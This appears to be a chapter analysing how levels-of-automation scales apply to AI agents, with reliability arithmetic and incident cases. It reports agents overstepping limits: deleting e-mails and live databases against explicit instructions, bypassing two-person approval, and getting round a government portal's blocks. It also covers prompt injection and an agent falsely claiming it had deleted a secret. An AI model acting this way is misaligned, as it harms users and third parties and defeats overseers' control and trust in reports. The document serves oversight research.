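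Sheridan and Verplank confined their scale to a single elemental step, which seems to favour the tool call as the unit to rate. But tool calls vary in how much they do. An agent can delete forty snapshots with one command or with forty, so a developer who approves every call could see one prompt or forty for the same result. Other calls, such as fetching the next page of a log, hardly involve a decision at all.

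A plan is closer to what the developer cares about, but it can be vague. "Delete old snapshots" doesn't specify how old. If the plan had named all forty snapshots, the deletion would be at level 5 on either reading, so the level depends partly on how much detail the agent wrote down. The same difficulty arises in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which describes agents that leave long-term planning to the user but lists the boundary between long-term and short-term planning as an open question.

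The size of the unit also affects whether a system seems to replace a person or only to help one. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lecture on algorithms. An agent that writes the code for one sorting method without help fully automates that task, but only assists the person preparing the lecture.

They deal with this by measuring autonomy against the size of the task. They split recorded runs of agents into nested steps, count the smallest steps to get a task's complexity, *k*, and calculate the agent's success rate at each complexity, SR(*k*). The agent's autonomy is the highest complexity at which it meets a chosen success rate, *H*:

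Autonomy = max {*k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H*}

Suppose an agent completes 95% of one-step tasks, 85% of four-step tasks and 60% of eight-step tasks. Its autonomy is 4 if the developer requires an 80% success rate, and 8 if 50% is enough. The formula also doesn't account for dips, so an agent that failed at two-step tasks but succeeded at four-step tasks would still score 4. That could matter because Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that agents had trouble retrieving information and coordinating with others, particularly on simpler tasks.

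This measure can help the developer decide how much to hand over, but it doesn't describe how much they have handed over. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a designer meant an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The two definitions differ in the same way as self-sufficiency and self-directedness, so an agent that has to consult its user before every action could score 8 on this measure and have almost no autonomy by Feng and colleagues' definition.

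*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more useful unit, the amount of work an agent completes between one point of user involvement and the next. In the backup task, that is one tool call in the strictest setting, everything after the plan in the middle setting, and the whole session in the loosest. The developer therefore sets the unit, which determines how much can go wrong before anyone can object.

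They analyzed 695 incidents from two public databases and found 12 kinds of failure in the interaction between people and agents, such as an error that nobody notices or a stop command that doesn't work. All 12 occurred both when a person took part in each contribution the agent made and when the agent led the work, but they took different forms. For example, a person who reads a wrong answer can ignore it, but if an agent has acted on that answer, it may already have changed the person's files.

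The databases contain only reported incidents, so they can't show how often each failure happens. The reports also weren't detailed enough to distinguish more than two bands of autonomy. The study supports looking at the gap between points of involvement, but not any particular number of levels.

### Loops, code and extra parties

An agent can also go through the same stage several times. If the tests fail because the new configuration names the wrong folder, the agent rereads the logs, edits the file again and reruns the tests. The developer approved one edit in the plan, but the agent may make several. A profile with a single level for each stage can't show that a person authorised the first edit and nobody looked at the others.

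Running tests is hard to assign to a single stage. The agent runs them to acquire information about whether the backup works, but a test that writes a trial backup also changes the disk. A designer who allows all information-gathering because reading is harmless would have to decide whether that permission covers tests.

Unlike a cockpit display that receives radar readings, an agent can be manipulated through what it reads. The model receives web pages and e-mails as text, just as it receives the developer's instructions, so someone can hide commands in them, an attack known as prompt injection. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes how a single e-mail could give an attacker access to every service linked to an agent. In the backup task, whoever wrote a web page about the error message might therefore influence which snapshots the agent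 deletes, even though the ten-level list doesn't include that person.

An agent that writes code causes a different problem, because function allocation begins with a list of functions and the agent can add to that list while it works. Suppose the agent decides that deleting snapshots by hand is wasteful and writes a script that runs every night and deletes any that are more than 90 days old. The developer approves the new file, so that step is at level 5. From the next night, the script deletes snapshots without asking anybody and, unless it also writes a log, without telling anybody. The single approval has created a second automated process near the top of the scale, which will keep running after the session ends.

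Approval software can't fully solve this. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their files, e-mail and other services, can require a person's approval before it runs a command. According to its documentation, an approval covers the exact request and, as far as possible, the local files it names, but the software doesn't account for every way a program may load other code. Once approved, a command can change any files its permissions allow. A developer asked to approve "run cleanup script" needs to read the script to know what it will do.

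The ten-level list has only a computer and a person, and the second agent adds another party. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI, so the first agent is the second agent's user. If the second agent asks to open a protected folder and the first agrees, the computer has acted with its user's approval, as at level 5, though no person took part. A shop or software company that requires "user approval" should therefore specify that the user must be human.

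Delegation can also pass on a person's authority. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, in which an engineer used the coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. AWS normally required two people to approve changes to live systems. Kiro took on the engineer's elevated access, bypassed that rule, and deleted and rebuilt its working environment. A service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. None of the ten levels describes a machine that acts on one person's authority when a process requires approval from two people.

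Other people may have no say. In the backup task, a colleague might have been keeping one of the forty snapshots for an audit. The deletion is level 7 for the developer, who sees it as it happens, but closer to level 9 for the colleague, who hears about it only if the agent's message mentions it. The list cannot give one action different levels for different people.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

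The backup task also contains a serious mistake, although no single step looks wrong. After the edit, the backup copies only what has changed since the last full copy, which is one of the forty old snapshots. When the agent deletes that snapshot, the new backups become almost useless because they record only changes to a copy that no longer exists.

The edit and the deletion are harmful only in combination, because the backup no longer copies everything each night. The tests pass because the agent runs them before it deletes anything. A developer who approves every call sees a sensible edit, a successful test and a routine clean-up, possibly several minutes apart.

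The developer is more likely to notice the mistake in the plan, where the two changes are two lines apart. But the plan doesn't name the snapshots, so the developer would also have to ask where the last full copy is. Seeing this mistake requires both the details in the single calls and the plan's outline of how the steps fit together.

Separate agents can produce the same kind of failure. The second agent might list every snapshot that nobody has changed for 90 days, a reasonable meaning of "old", and the first agent might read the list as snapshots that nobody needs. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents in this way, and that when the agents belong to different organisations, the problem may be beyond any single organisation's controls.

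### A hundred steps at 99% reliability

Most long tasks also include steps that go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*. For 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Reliability per step | Chance that 9 steps all succeed | Chance that 100 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
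| 95% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 91% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of a faultless run falls below half after 69 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps it can take at the same overall chance of success. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% may be barely noticeable on a single tool call, but it lets the agent manage a job about twice as long.

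The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and in real tasks they usually aren't. If the agent misreads the logs at the start, the plan, the edit and the deletion may all be wrong for the same reason. When failures cluster like this, more runs have none. At one extreme, one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the other 99 are perfect, so each step succeeds 99% of the time and 99% of runs are faultless. At the other extreme, every run fails at exactly one step, and the failures are spread evenly across the steps. Each step still succeeds 99% of the time, but no run is faultless. With a 99% success rate per step, the share of faultless runs can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 99%, depending on how the failures are related.

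If 99% is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step did, multiplying those chances gives 37% whether or not the steps are independent. But a developer who tests each tool separately doesn't measure this conditional chance. To measure it, they would have to test the tool in the middle of long tasks, after the agent has worked through dozens of other steps.

The formula also counts a run as failed after one error, though an agent can notice a failed test and try again. If tests reveal nine out of ten errors and the agent always repairs those, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of finishing 100 steps with no remaining error rises from 37% to about 90%. Reid and colleagues note that errors surface quickly in software work because programs can check the results. They worry more about long-term planning, where nobody can check whether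 a plan was the best one and early errors compound.

Software checks can fail too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that an agent made by Lovable, a company whose product builds applications from written requests, wrote a login check with reversed logic that admitted the people it should have blocked. Nothing in the building and publishing process caught the mistake, and more than 170 applications went out with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records. Because the errors were not independent, a reliability figure based on independent runs would have been a poor guide to the risk.

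Counting steps also gives every error the same weight. A badly worded web search and the deletion of the last full copy each count as one failure, though only the deletion is hard to undo. The formula can't detect the main mistake in the backup task, because each step succeeded when judged on its own.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that success rates in software engineering dropped sharply as tasks needed more steps. This is consistent with errors compounding, but longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, so the drop doesn't show that errors were independent. The 37% figure is best used as a warning that reliable single steps don't guarantee a good result.

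### When the agent decides whether to ask

In the loosest setting, the agent doesn't need approval for anything, but it may still stop before the deletion and ask whether the developer wants to lose forty snapshots. That step is at level 5 if the agent asks and waits, and at level 7 if it goes ahead. The level depends on what the model produces at that moment, even though the developer's setting is the same.

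On the early scales, a designer decided when the computer would consult a person. A software agent partly decides this itself, so its designer may not know its level in advance. The designer could run the backup task a hundred times on a copy of the system and count how often the agent asks before deleting. If it asks 96 times, an accurate description is level 5 in those runs and level 7 in the other four, which may be the runs that matter.

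Asking also depends on the judgement it is supposed to check. If an agent overlooks the possibility that the last full copy is among the forty, it won't stop for that reason, and its user gets no warning. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably detect that a decision depends on the user's preferences, so that it pauses at the right time.

An agent can also act when asked only for advice. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that a journalist asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to his card. He had asked for something like level 4, a suggestion, but the agent had everything it needed to pay.

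The obvious remedy is to tell the agent when to ask. In February 2026 a well-publicised case showed how that can fail.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had been running OpenClaw on a Mac mini. According to her posts, reported in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent had worked well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. She then told it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

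The real inbox was much larger, and its e-mails filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. OpenClaw then performed compaction, replacing earlier text with a shorter version so that the session could continue. Yue believes her instruction was lost at this point. Screenshots described in The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* show the agent announcing that it would trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes there.

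Published accounts disagree about the damage. According to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry, the agent reportedly tried to delete e-mails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that it deleted hundreds. At a technology conference the following week, the researcher Kate Crawford described the loss of an entire inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Wang, Zhu and colleagues wrote that more than 200 e-mails were "irreversibly deleted".

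The word "irreversibly" probably goes too far. The agent's message in the screenshots described trashing and archiving hundreds of e-mails, but archived messages still exist, and mail services usually keep trashed ones for a time. These accounts appear to rest on Yue's posts and screenshots, and TechCrunch reported in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. It is reasonable to accept that the agent removed many e-mails from the inbox without approval, but not that they were permanently lost.

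The cause is uncertain as well. TechCrunch suggests the agent may have skipped Yue's latest instruction and gone back to the ones she had used for the toy inbox. Yue had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but she thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

When she later asked whether it remembered her rule, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is poor evidence that the rule had survived compaction and was still in the agent's context when it emptied the inbox. Her question had just restated the rule, so the model could have produced the same reply either way.

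Yue's instruction corresponds to level 5 on the ten-level list, where the computer acts if the person approves. The agent's behaviour fits level 7 better than level 6, because although it announced the deletion and she tried to veto it, her vetoes had no effect.

A third level is the one the software permitted. OpenClaw's documentation, in a copy from May 2026, states that by default the product runs commands on a single trusted user's computer without approval prompts. That doesn't establish how Yue had set her copy in February. If she was using that default, the software permitted level 7 from her first day with the toy inbox, and only the instruction kept the agent at level 5.

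Whether an instruction sets a level therefore depends on whether a level is meant to describe behaviour or limit it. Level 5 may have accurately described the agent's behaviour for weeks, but it was never a limit on what the agent could do. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request, which the agent weighs against other requests. They also cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025, despite an explicit freeze on changes and repeated instructions to leave things alone.

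A manager who tells an office assistant to wait for approval can usually rely on that instruction, even if the assistant has a key to the filing cabinet, because the assistant can be expected to remember it however many files there are. A software agent can lose the instruction when a large inbox triggers compaction. Yue's test could not reveal this problem because the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of good behaviour were evidence only about small inboxes.

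After the incident, the agent wrote the rule into a memory file. Tom's Hardware explains that such a file effectively survives compaction, which makes the rule harder to lose. But the rule is still an instruction that the model has to read and follow. Approval settings, by contrast, are enforced by the computer that runs the command, according to OpenClaw's documentation, so a command that needs approval waits even if the model has lost all its instructions.

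The same distinction may explain why Yue's messages failed. Commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to the single word "stop", but she had phrased her orders differently. If they were right, the software would have handled "stop" as a command but passed her longer messages to the model as text to interpret. A description of an agent's automation should therefore include both the level set in its instructions and the highest level its software permits. For Yue's agent, those may have been 5 and 7.

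### The defence: profiles, changing levels and supervision

A defender of the classic taxonomies could reply, as with the drone, that levels apply to single steps, like those in the table of the backup task, and that it is a mistake to ask for the level of a whole agent.

Parasuraman and colleagues gave each stage its own level, and a developer can extend the idea to particular functions. For the backup task, they might choose these:

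- **Reading logs and searching the web:** level 7, so that the agent doesn't interrupt for routine work.
- **Editing the configuration:** level 5, with the exact change on the screen.
- **Deleting snapshots:** level 4, so that the agent names the snapshots and the developer deletes them.
- **Publishing:** level 5, after a trial restore from the new backup.

This profile is more useful than any overall level. It would stop the agent from deleting the last full copy, and the trial restore would check whether the repair works after the deletion. The ten-level list helps the developer specify each choice, but recognizing that a restore was needed took knowledge of backups.

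Levels can also change during a task. Endsley's version of levels allows for this, so a session that begins at level 5 and moves to level 7 once the tests pass still fits the theory. This account works when the developer changes the level or writes a fixed rule for changing it. It works less well when the change depends on the model's output, as when an agent asks before one deletion but not before the next. The developer can use the scale to describe what happened afterwards, but couldn't have used it to predict what the agent would do.

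Supervisory control is the best counterexample to the claim that the early research ignored long sequences. SUPERMAN's nut program already acted and observed in a loop, without approval for each turn. The supervisor's five jobs also describe quite well what a developer does with an agent.

But SUPERMAN's operator had programmed every step and so knew everything the program could do, whereas the developer typed one request and left the agent to work out the rest. Wang, Zhu and colleagues similarly point out that the research as a whole studied trained operators of machines with fixed functions, while ordinary people now give agents open-ended tasks in everyday language.

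An operator also needs time to intervene, and an arm under water moves slowly enough to allow some. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent in the code editor Cursor that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. A developer watching closely might have had time to read the command, but little time to stop it.

The defence is strongest for an agent with a few narrow tools. The refund program can look up an order, draft a message and request a payment, so the shop can give each tool a level and have the software enforce it. The defence is weakest for an agent with command-line access, because that one tool can read, edit, delete and publish. The profile then has a single row, and any level the developer picks will be too strict for reading logs or too loose for deleting snapshots. The developer could replace the command line with a separate tool for each job,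 but the agent could then do only the jobs someone had anticipated.

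## Does a higher level mean a more dangerous action?

A level of automation describes who decides and who finds out afterwards. It does not describe what the machine can damage.

An agent whose only tool is a calculator is at level 10 of the short list if it runs all night unwatched, chooses its own sums and ignores everyone. An agent that can run any command on the live database a company's customers depend on is at level 5 if it asks before every step. The calculator agent can waste electricity and produce a wrong number, while the database agent can delete every customer record if someone carelessly approves the wrong command.

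A rough formula shows how the level fits in:

Expected loss per step = chance the step is wrong × chance nobody stops it × cost of the damage

Suppose each agent gets one step in 1,000 wrong. Nobody checks the calculator agent, and a wrong sum costs £5, so its expected loss is 0.001 × 1 × £5, or half a penny per step. The developer catches 95% of the database agent's wrong commands, but each one that gets through costs £2 million, so its expected loss is 0.001 × 0.05 × £2,000,000, or £100 per step. The two agents would be equally risky only if the developer missed just one wrong command in 400,000.

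The level mainly affects the middle term. If the developer stopped checking the database agent, its expected loss would rise twentyfold, to £2,000 per step. A higher level therefore means more danger when the action stays the same, but the level is a poor guide to danger when comparing agents that can do different things.

### Reversibility, reach and permissions

At least four other variables affect how much harm an action can do.

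| Variable | What it covers | Calculator agent | Database agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Whether, and at what cost, anyone can undo the effects | Run the sum again | Restore a backup, if there is one |
| Reach | Which systems and people the action can affect | Whoever uses the answer | Every customer, and every program that uses the database |
| Permissions | What the surrounding software allows the agent to do | Arithmetic | Any command |
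| Effects on third parties | What happens to people who approved nothing | Usually very little | Customers may lose their records |

It is easy to confuse an agent's permissions with the reach of its actions. An agent may have permission to edit only one configuration file, but if a hundred servers copy that file, the edit reaches all of them. In the Kiro incident, the agent got its permissions from one engineer, but the outage affected people in mainland China who, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out, had never interacted with the agent.

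Approval doesn't protect third parties unless the person approving thinks of them. A click on "approve" shows only that the developer agrees.

According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, current practice treats a lower level of autonomy as a safeguard, but some of the 695 incidents they studied involved failures that this safeguard would miss. They found that what people can see, stop or undo depends on both the model and how a company deploys the agent. Incident reports rarely recorded the scope of an agent's actions consistently, so the study can't show how much of the harm came from broad scope and how much from a lack of supervision.

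### Why approval doesn't make an action reversible

In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) argue that reversibility is a property of the action and its tools, while approval is part of the interaction design. Whether anyone can undo an action depends on what the tool does and how practical it is to reverse. For example, a clerk's approval doesn't make a payment easier to recover.

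Building on a distinction made by Feng and colleagues, they use "agency" for what a system can perceive and affect, and rank it separately from autonomy. Their five levels of agency are:

1. working only from material that someone supplies;
2. using safe local tools;
3. reading outside sources without changing them;
4. making outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts;
5. making outside changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

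An agent can be high on one scale and low on the other. One of their example agents updates official records or sends formal notices, but only when a person triggers each step. Another continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings, but cannot alter official records. They consider both workable under strict regulation. An agent that carried out an entire procurement process by itself would be high on both scales, the combination they consider hardest to deploy.

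Because of this separation, a designer can reduce danger by changing the tool as well as by adding approvals. Safin and Balta use the term "tool fencing" for a limit built into the tool, like the payment system's cap on refunds. With write staging, the agent's change goes into a draft or holding area until someone commits it. In the backup task, for example, the agent could move the forty snapshots to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them. The developer could then reasonably let it work at level 7, because the last full copy would still exist when somebody tried to restore the backup and failed.

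Approval and reversibility are partly related, because the chance to undo an action can expire. If the holding folder empties after 30 days, a developer who discovers the mistake on day 31 is too late to undo it. Notification, which separates level 7 from levels 8 and 9, can therefore determine whether the developer finds out in time.

Safin and Balta also link the two scales. An agent with more autonomy gives people fewer chances to correct its errors, so they recommend limiting its agency to what the model can handle alone. They sketch curves of equally workable combinations, but the curves are qualitative, so a designer can't use them to determine how much supervision a particular tool needs.

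Even deciding whether an action is reversible can be difficult. In one of their worked examples, a public body uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the right department. They class the emailing as reversible and describe the recipients as a natural check on errors. A recipient can forward a misdirected document, but has probably read it by then. If it contains somebody's medical details, forwarding it doesn't undo the disclosure.

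### A different level for each kind of action

A designer can take some account of these variables by setting a level for each kind of action. A shop owner who is cautious about a new agent might begin with these levels from the short list:

| Action | Example | Can the shop undo it? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Looking up an order | There is no change to undo | 8: the agent reads, and reports only if asked |
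| Writing | Adding a note to the order | Yes, from the edit history | 7: the agent writes, then tells the clerk |
| Sending | Emailing a customer about a delay | No, but the shop can send a correction | 6: the agent sends the email in an hour unless the clerk objects |
| Spending | Refunding £40 | Perhaps, if the customer returns the money | 5: the agent pays if the clerk approves |
| Deleting | Removing a customer's account | Only from a backup | 4: the agent suggests, and the clerk deletes |

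Here, higher levels go with actions likely to do less damage, as one would expect from a careful designer. But someone who sees only "level 8" can't tell whether the owner chose it because the action was harmless or without considering the harm.

The categories are also broad. Refunds of £4 and £4,000 both count as spending, and deleting a duplicate draft is much safer than deleting an account. The owner could divide the rows further, or reduce the risk by having the agent deactivate accounts instead of deleting them.

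As in the backup task, actions that are harmless alone can do harm together. An agent that can read customers' addresses and email a supplier can send the supplier the addresses. The clerk has an hour to object but may see only a routine email with an attachment. To prevent this, the shop could require approval for any outside email once the agent has read personal data.

The judgement about reading is the least secure in the table. Reading looks harmless because it leaves the shop's records unchanged. Safin and Balta make a similar assumption when they rank reading outside sources below every kind of outside writing. They argue that a read-only monitor has little risk of serious wrong action because it can't alter official records. This is convincing for published legislation, but less so for files that somebody wants to keep private.

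### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, reported that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

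Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The dates below are in Australian time, which is why some reports put the access on 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
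| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for security tip-offs |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach |

OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. In its review, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held aggregated figures and no individual medical histories.

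The agent does not seem to have changed anything on the portal apart from the test file. The breach consisted almost entirely of reading files that their owner had not made public. In the four-stage model, this is information acquisition, the stage a designer would normally worry about least.

The damage appears to have been limited. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in The Guardian, gives no figure for any loss and reports that Albanese called the privacy consequences minor. The public account of what the agent read depends heavily on OpenAI's review. But the danger of reading files depends on what they contain and who is entitled to see them. If the server had held patients' histories, the same kind of action would have done far more harm.

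Reading is also hard to reverse. Services Australia could repair the portal and OpenAI could delete its copies, but neither could undo the disclosure, just as no one could undo sending the customer's address to a stranger.

The case also shows a weakness in treating permissions as a measure of reach. A designer who relies on permissions alone assumes that every barrier will hold. Here, according to Albanese, the portal had blocked the agent, which then found a way around the blocks. OpenAI, the agent's developer, said that its models "took actions we did not intend".

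A lower level of automation might not have helped much either. A person asked to approve a search of Medicare statistics would probably have agreed, since that was the agent's assignment. Their approval would have been useful only if the approval request had made clear that the files were not public.

### Who finds out, and when

OpenAI's email came 84 days after the access, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI had known for about a month by then. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary hearing that it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

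The levels are awkward to apply here because OpenAI and the Australian government had such different relationships to the agent. For OpenAI, the agent resembled level 8, because evidence of what it had done was available but the company found it only in a later review of what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia had not delegated anything to the agent, so strictly speaking no level applied to Services Australia.

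In practice, the government depended on OpenAI being willing to tell it about the incident. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech Television report that draws on Reuters, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that disclosing such incidents was up to them. This resembles level 9, where the computer informs the person only if it decides to, except that here a company decides.

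In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a company's live database. It then reported, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze", as quoted by Wang, Zhu and colleagues. The company's founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

The agent's report did not prevent the loss, but the founder learned from it that there was something to repair. Even without a report, a missing production database soon becomes obvious because the programs that rely on it stop working. Reading files can go unnoticed because the files stay in place and programs can keep working. Australian government systems did not detect the Medicare access, and Jose and Thomas report that the official investigation would examine why.

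Deletion can therefore be easier to notice than reading and, with a good backup, easier to reverse, but it isn't safer in general. Deleting data could put a company without a backup out of business, while reading a public web page harms nobody. The shop's table still needs at least one change. Looking up product information could stay at level 8, but opening a file of customers' personal details might need level 5. Files the agent should never open need a technical block, and the ten levels have no rank for an action that should remain forbidden even if a clerk approves it.

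### More access than understanding

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what agents did when they had wide permissions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with agents built on OpenClaw for two weeks, and some of the researchers deliberately tried to cause failures. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access, and they could edit their own operating instructions. They ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

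The study compares the agents' competence with their actions using a scale from 0 to 5 that one of its authors, Reuth Mirsky, published in 2025. At level 2, an agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks by itself. At level 3, it can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. Shapira and colleagues conclude that their agents took actions appropriate to level 4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration, but had only a level 2 understanding.

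In one case, an agent turned short requests into permanent background processes with no stopping condition, then reported success. In another, an agent trying to keep a secret had no tool for deleting a single email, so it disabled its email client. It claimed to have deleted the secret, but the data remained recoverable. The missing tool did not make the agent safer, because its broader permissions still allowed a more drastic step.

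They also found that the agents had no reliable representation of whom they served, who else their actions might affect, or what they owed to each. This matters most for third parties, who cannot approve or reject an agent's actions. An agent is unlikely to pause for someone's sake if nothing in its design identifies that person as affected.

The comparison between levels 2 and 4 is a judgement based on case studies, and the experiment did not score the agents. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their eleven cases show that such failures can happen but not how often. Unrestricted access may also have made failures more likely, though the study set out to examine agents with that access.

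The agents were not especially independent. People initiated most of their actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this. Still, the agents did serious damage, and the commands they could run explain that much better than the idea that danger simply rises with autonomy.

### The reply from the four-stage model

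Under the 2000 model, designers are already supposed to consider how serious a decision's consequences could be before they settle on a level, so it would be unfair to say that the early researchers forgot about danger. A designer who followed their procedure would not treat the calculator and the production database the same way just because both belonged to software agents.

The consequences of an action help determine which level is chosen, but people afterwards quote only the level. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example requires approval for blood tests because the program's mistakes are frequent, and for antibiotics because they can be deadly. Both end up at level 5. A manager who knows only the level can't tell why approval is required, and may relax both rules when the program becomes more accurate. That could be sensible for the blood tests, but the remaining mistakes with antibiotics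 would be just as deadly as before.

This loss of information was less serious for older machines. An autopilot's connections to an aircraft rarely change between flights, so a designer's assessment of the consequences can stay valid for years. A software agent can acquire a new tool in an afternoon. Safin and Balta note that the same model may have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another.

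Suppose an engineer gives the shop's refund agent a tool for deleting customer accounts. The agent still asks before every step, so it is still at level 5, but the clerk who used to approve £40 refunds now approves account deletions with the same button.

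## Does asking for approval keep people in control of an agent?

At level 5 of the short ten-level list, the computer acts if a person approves, so the person keeps control only by noticing when a request is wrong. Pilots in a simulator often failed to do so, more than twenty years before software agents began asking for permission.

### Pilots who agreed to the wrong action

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents. Air traffic control sent clearances (instructions such as a new altitude), the aircraft's automated systems then proposed goals and actions, and the pilots had to judge those proposals. Each descent contained a different conflict that a pilot could resolve only by refusing a proposal or stepping in.

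Some of the conflicts were in the clearance itself, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft (Olson and Sarter, 1999, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*). Others arose in the implementation, when the automation did less or more than the pilot expected, or did the job in an unexpected way.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially when short of time, so they let through actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss these when the automation did more than they expected.

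*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes automation that does more than the pilot asked. When a 757 pilot enters a new landing runway, the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent, and the pilot often doesn't notice. The computer's designers assumed that the pilot would want a new descent path, since a change of runway often means landing in the opposite direction. But if the aircraft is only switching to a parallel runway, controllers still expect it to keep to the old limits.

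Part of the reason is that pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to look at the displays that would confirm what they expect, so a pilot who has changed the runway checks the runway shown on the display. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who did open the page with the necessary information still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

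Olson's doctoral thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), also links missed conflicts to high trust in air traffic control and to low trust in the automation. It makes sense that high trust in the controller would matter, because a pilot who has it has little reason to question a clearance. The link to low trust in the automation is odd, since distrust ought to make people check more. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it less and had no clear idea of what it should be doing.

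The pilots were professionals flying a type of aircraft they knew, unlike the students in most earlier experiments on breakdowns, so inexperience is a poor explanation for the result. Every descent also contained a conflict, which should have made the pilots more suspicious as they went on. They might have missed even more in ordinary flying, where nearly every proposal is sound.

### From approving to interrupting

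Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws partly on records of how people supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in everyday use. At that time, the agent asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to approving all actions automatically.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 past sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
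| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 past sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. In the terms used for the early scales, many users move from management by consent to management by exception as they gain experience.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of supervision, and argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but even experienced users did not interrupt about 91% of turns.

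People's reasons for interrupting also weaken the case that interruptions replace approval as a safeguard. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but many were probably help with the work. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

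Interrupting also needs good timing. A user may step in too early and stop work that was going well, or wait until it is too late. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, called this the dilemma of management by exception, after an experiment in which controllers, pilots and dispatchers worked under the rules of a planned air traffic system. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough to watch. But by early January, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch a screen for that long.

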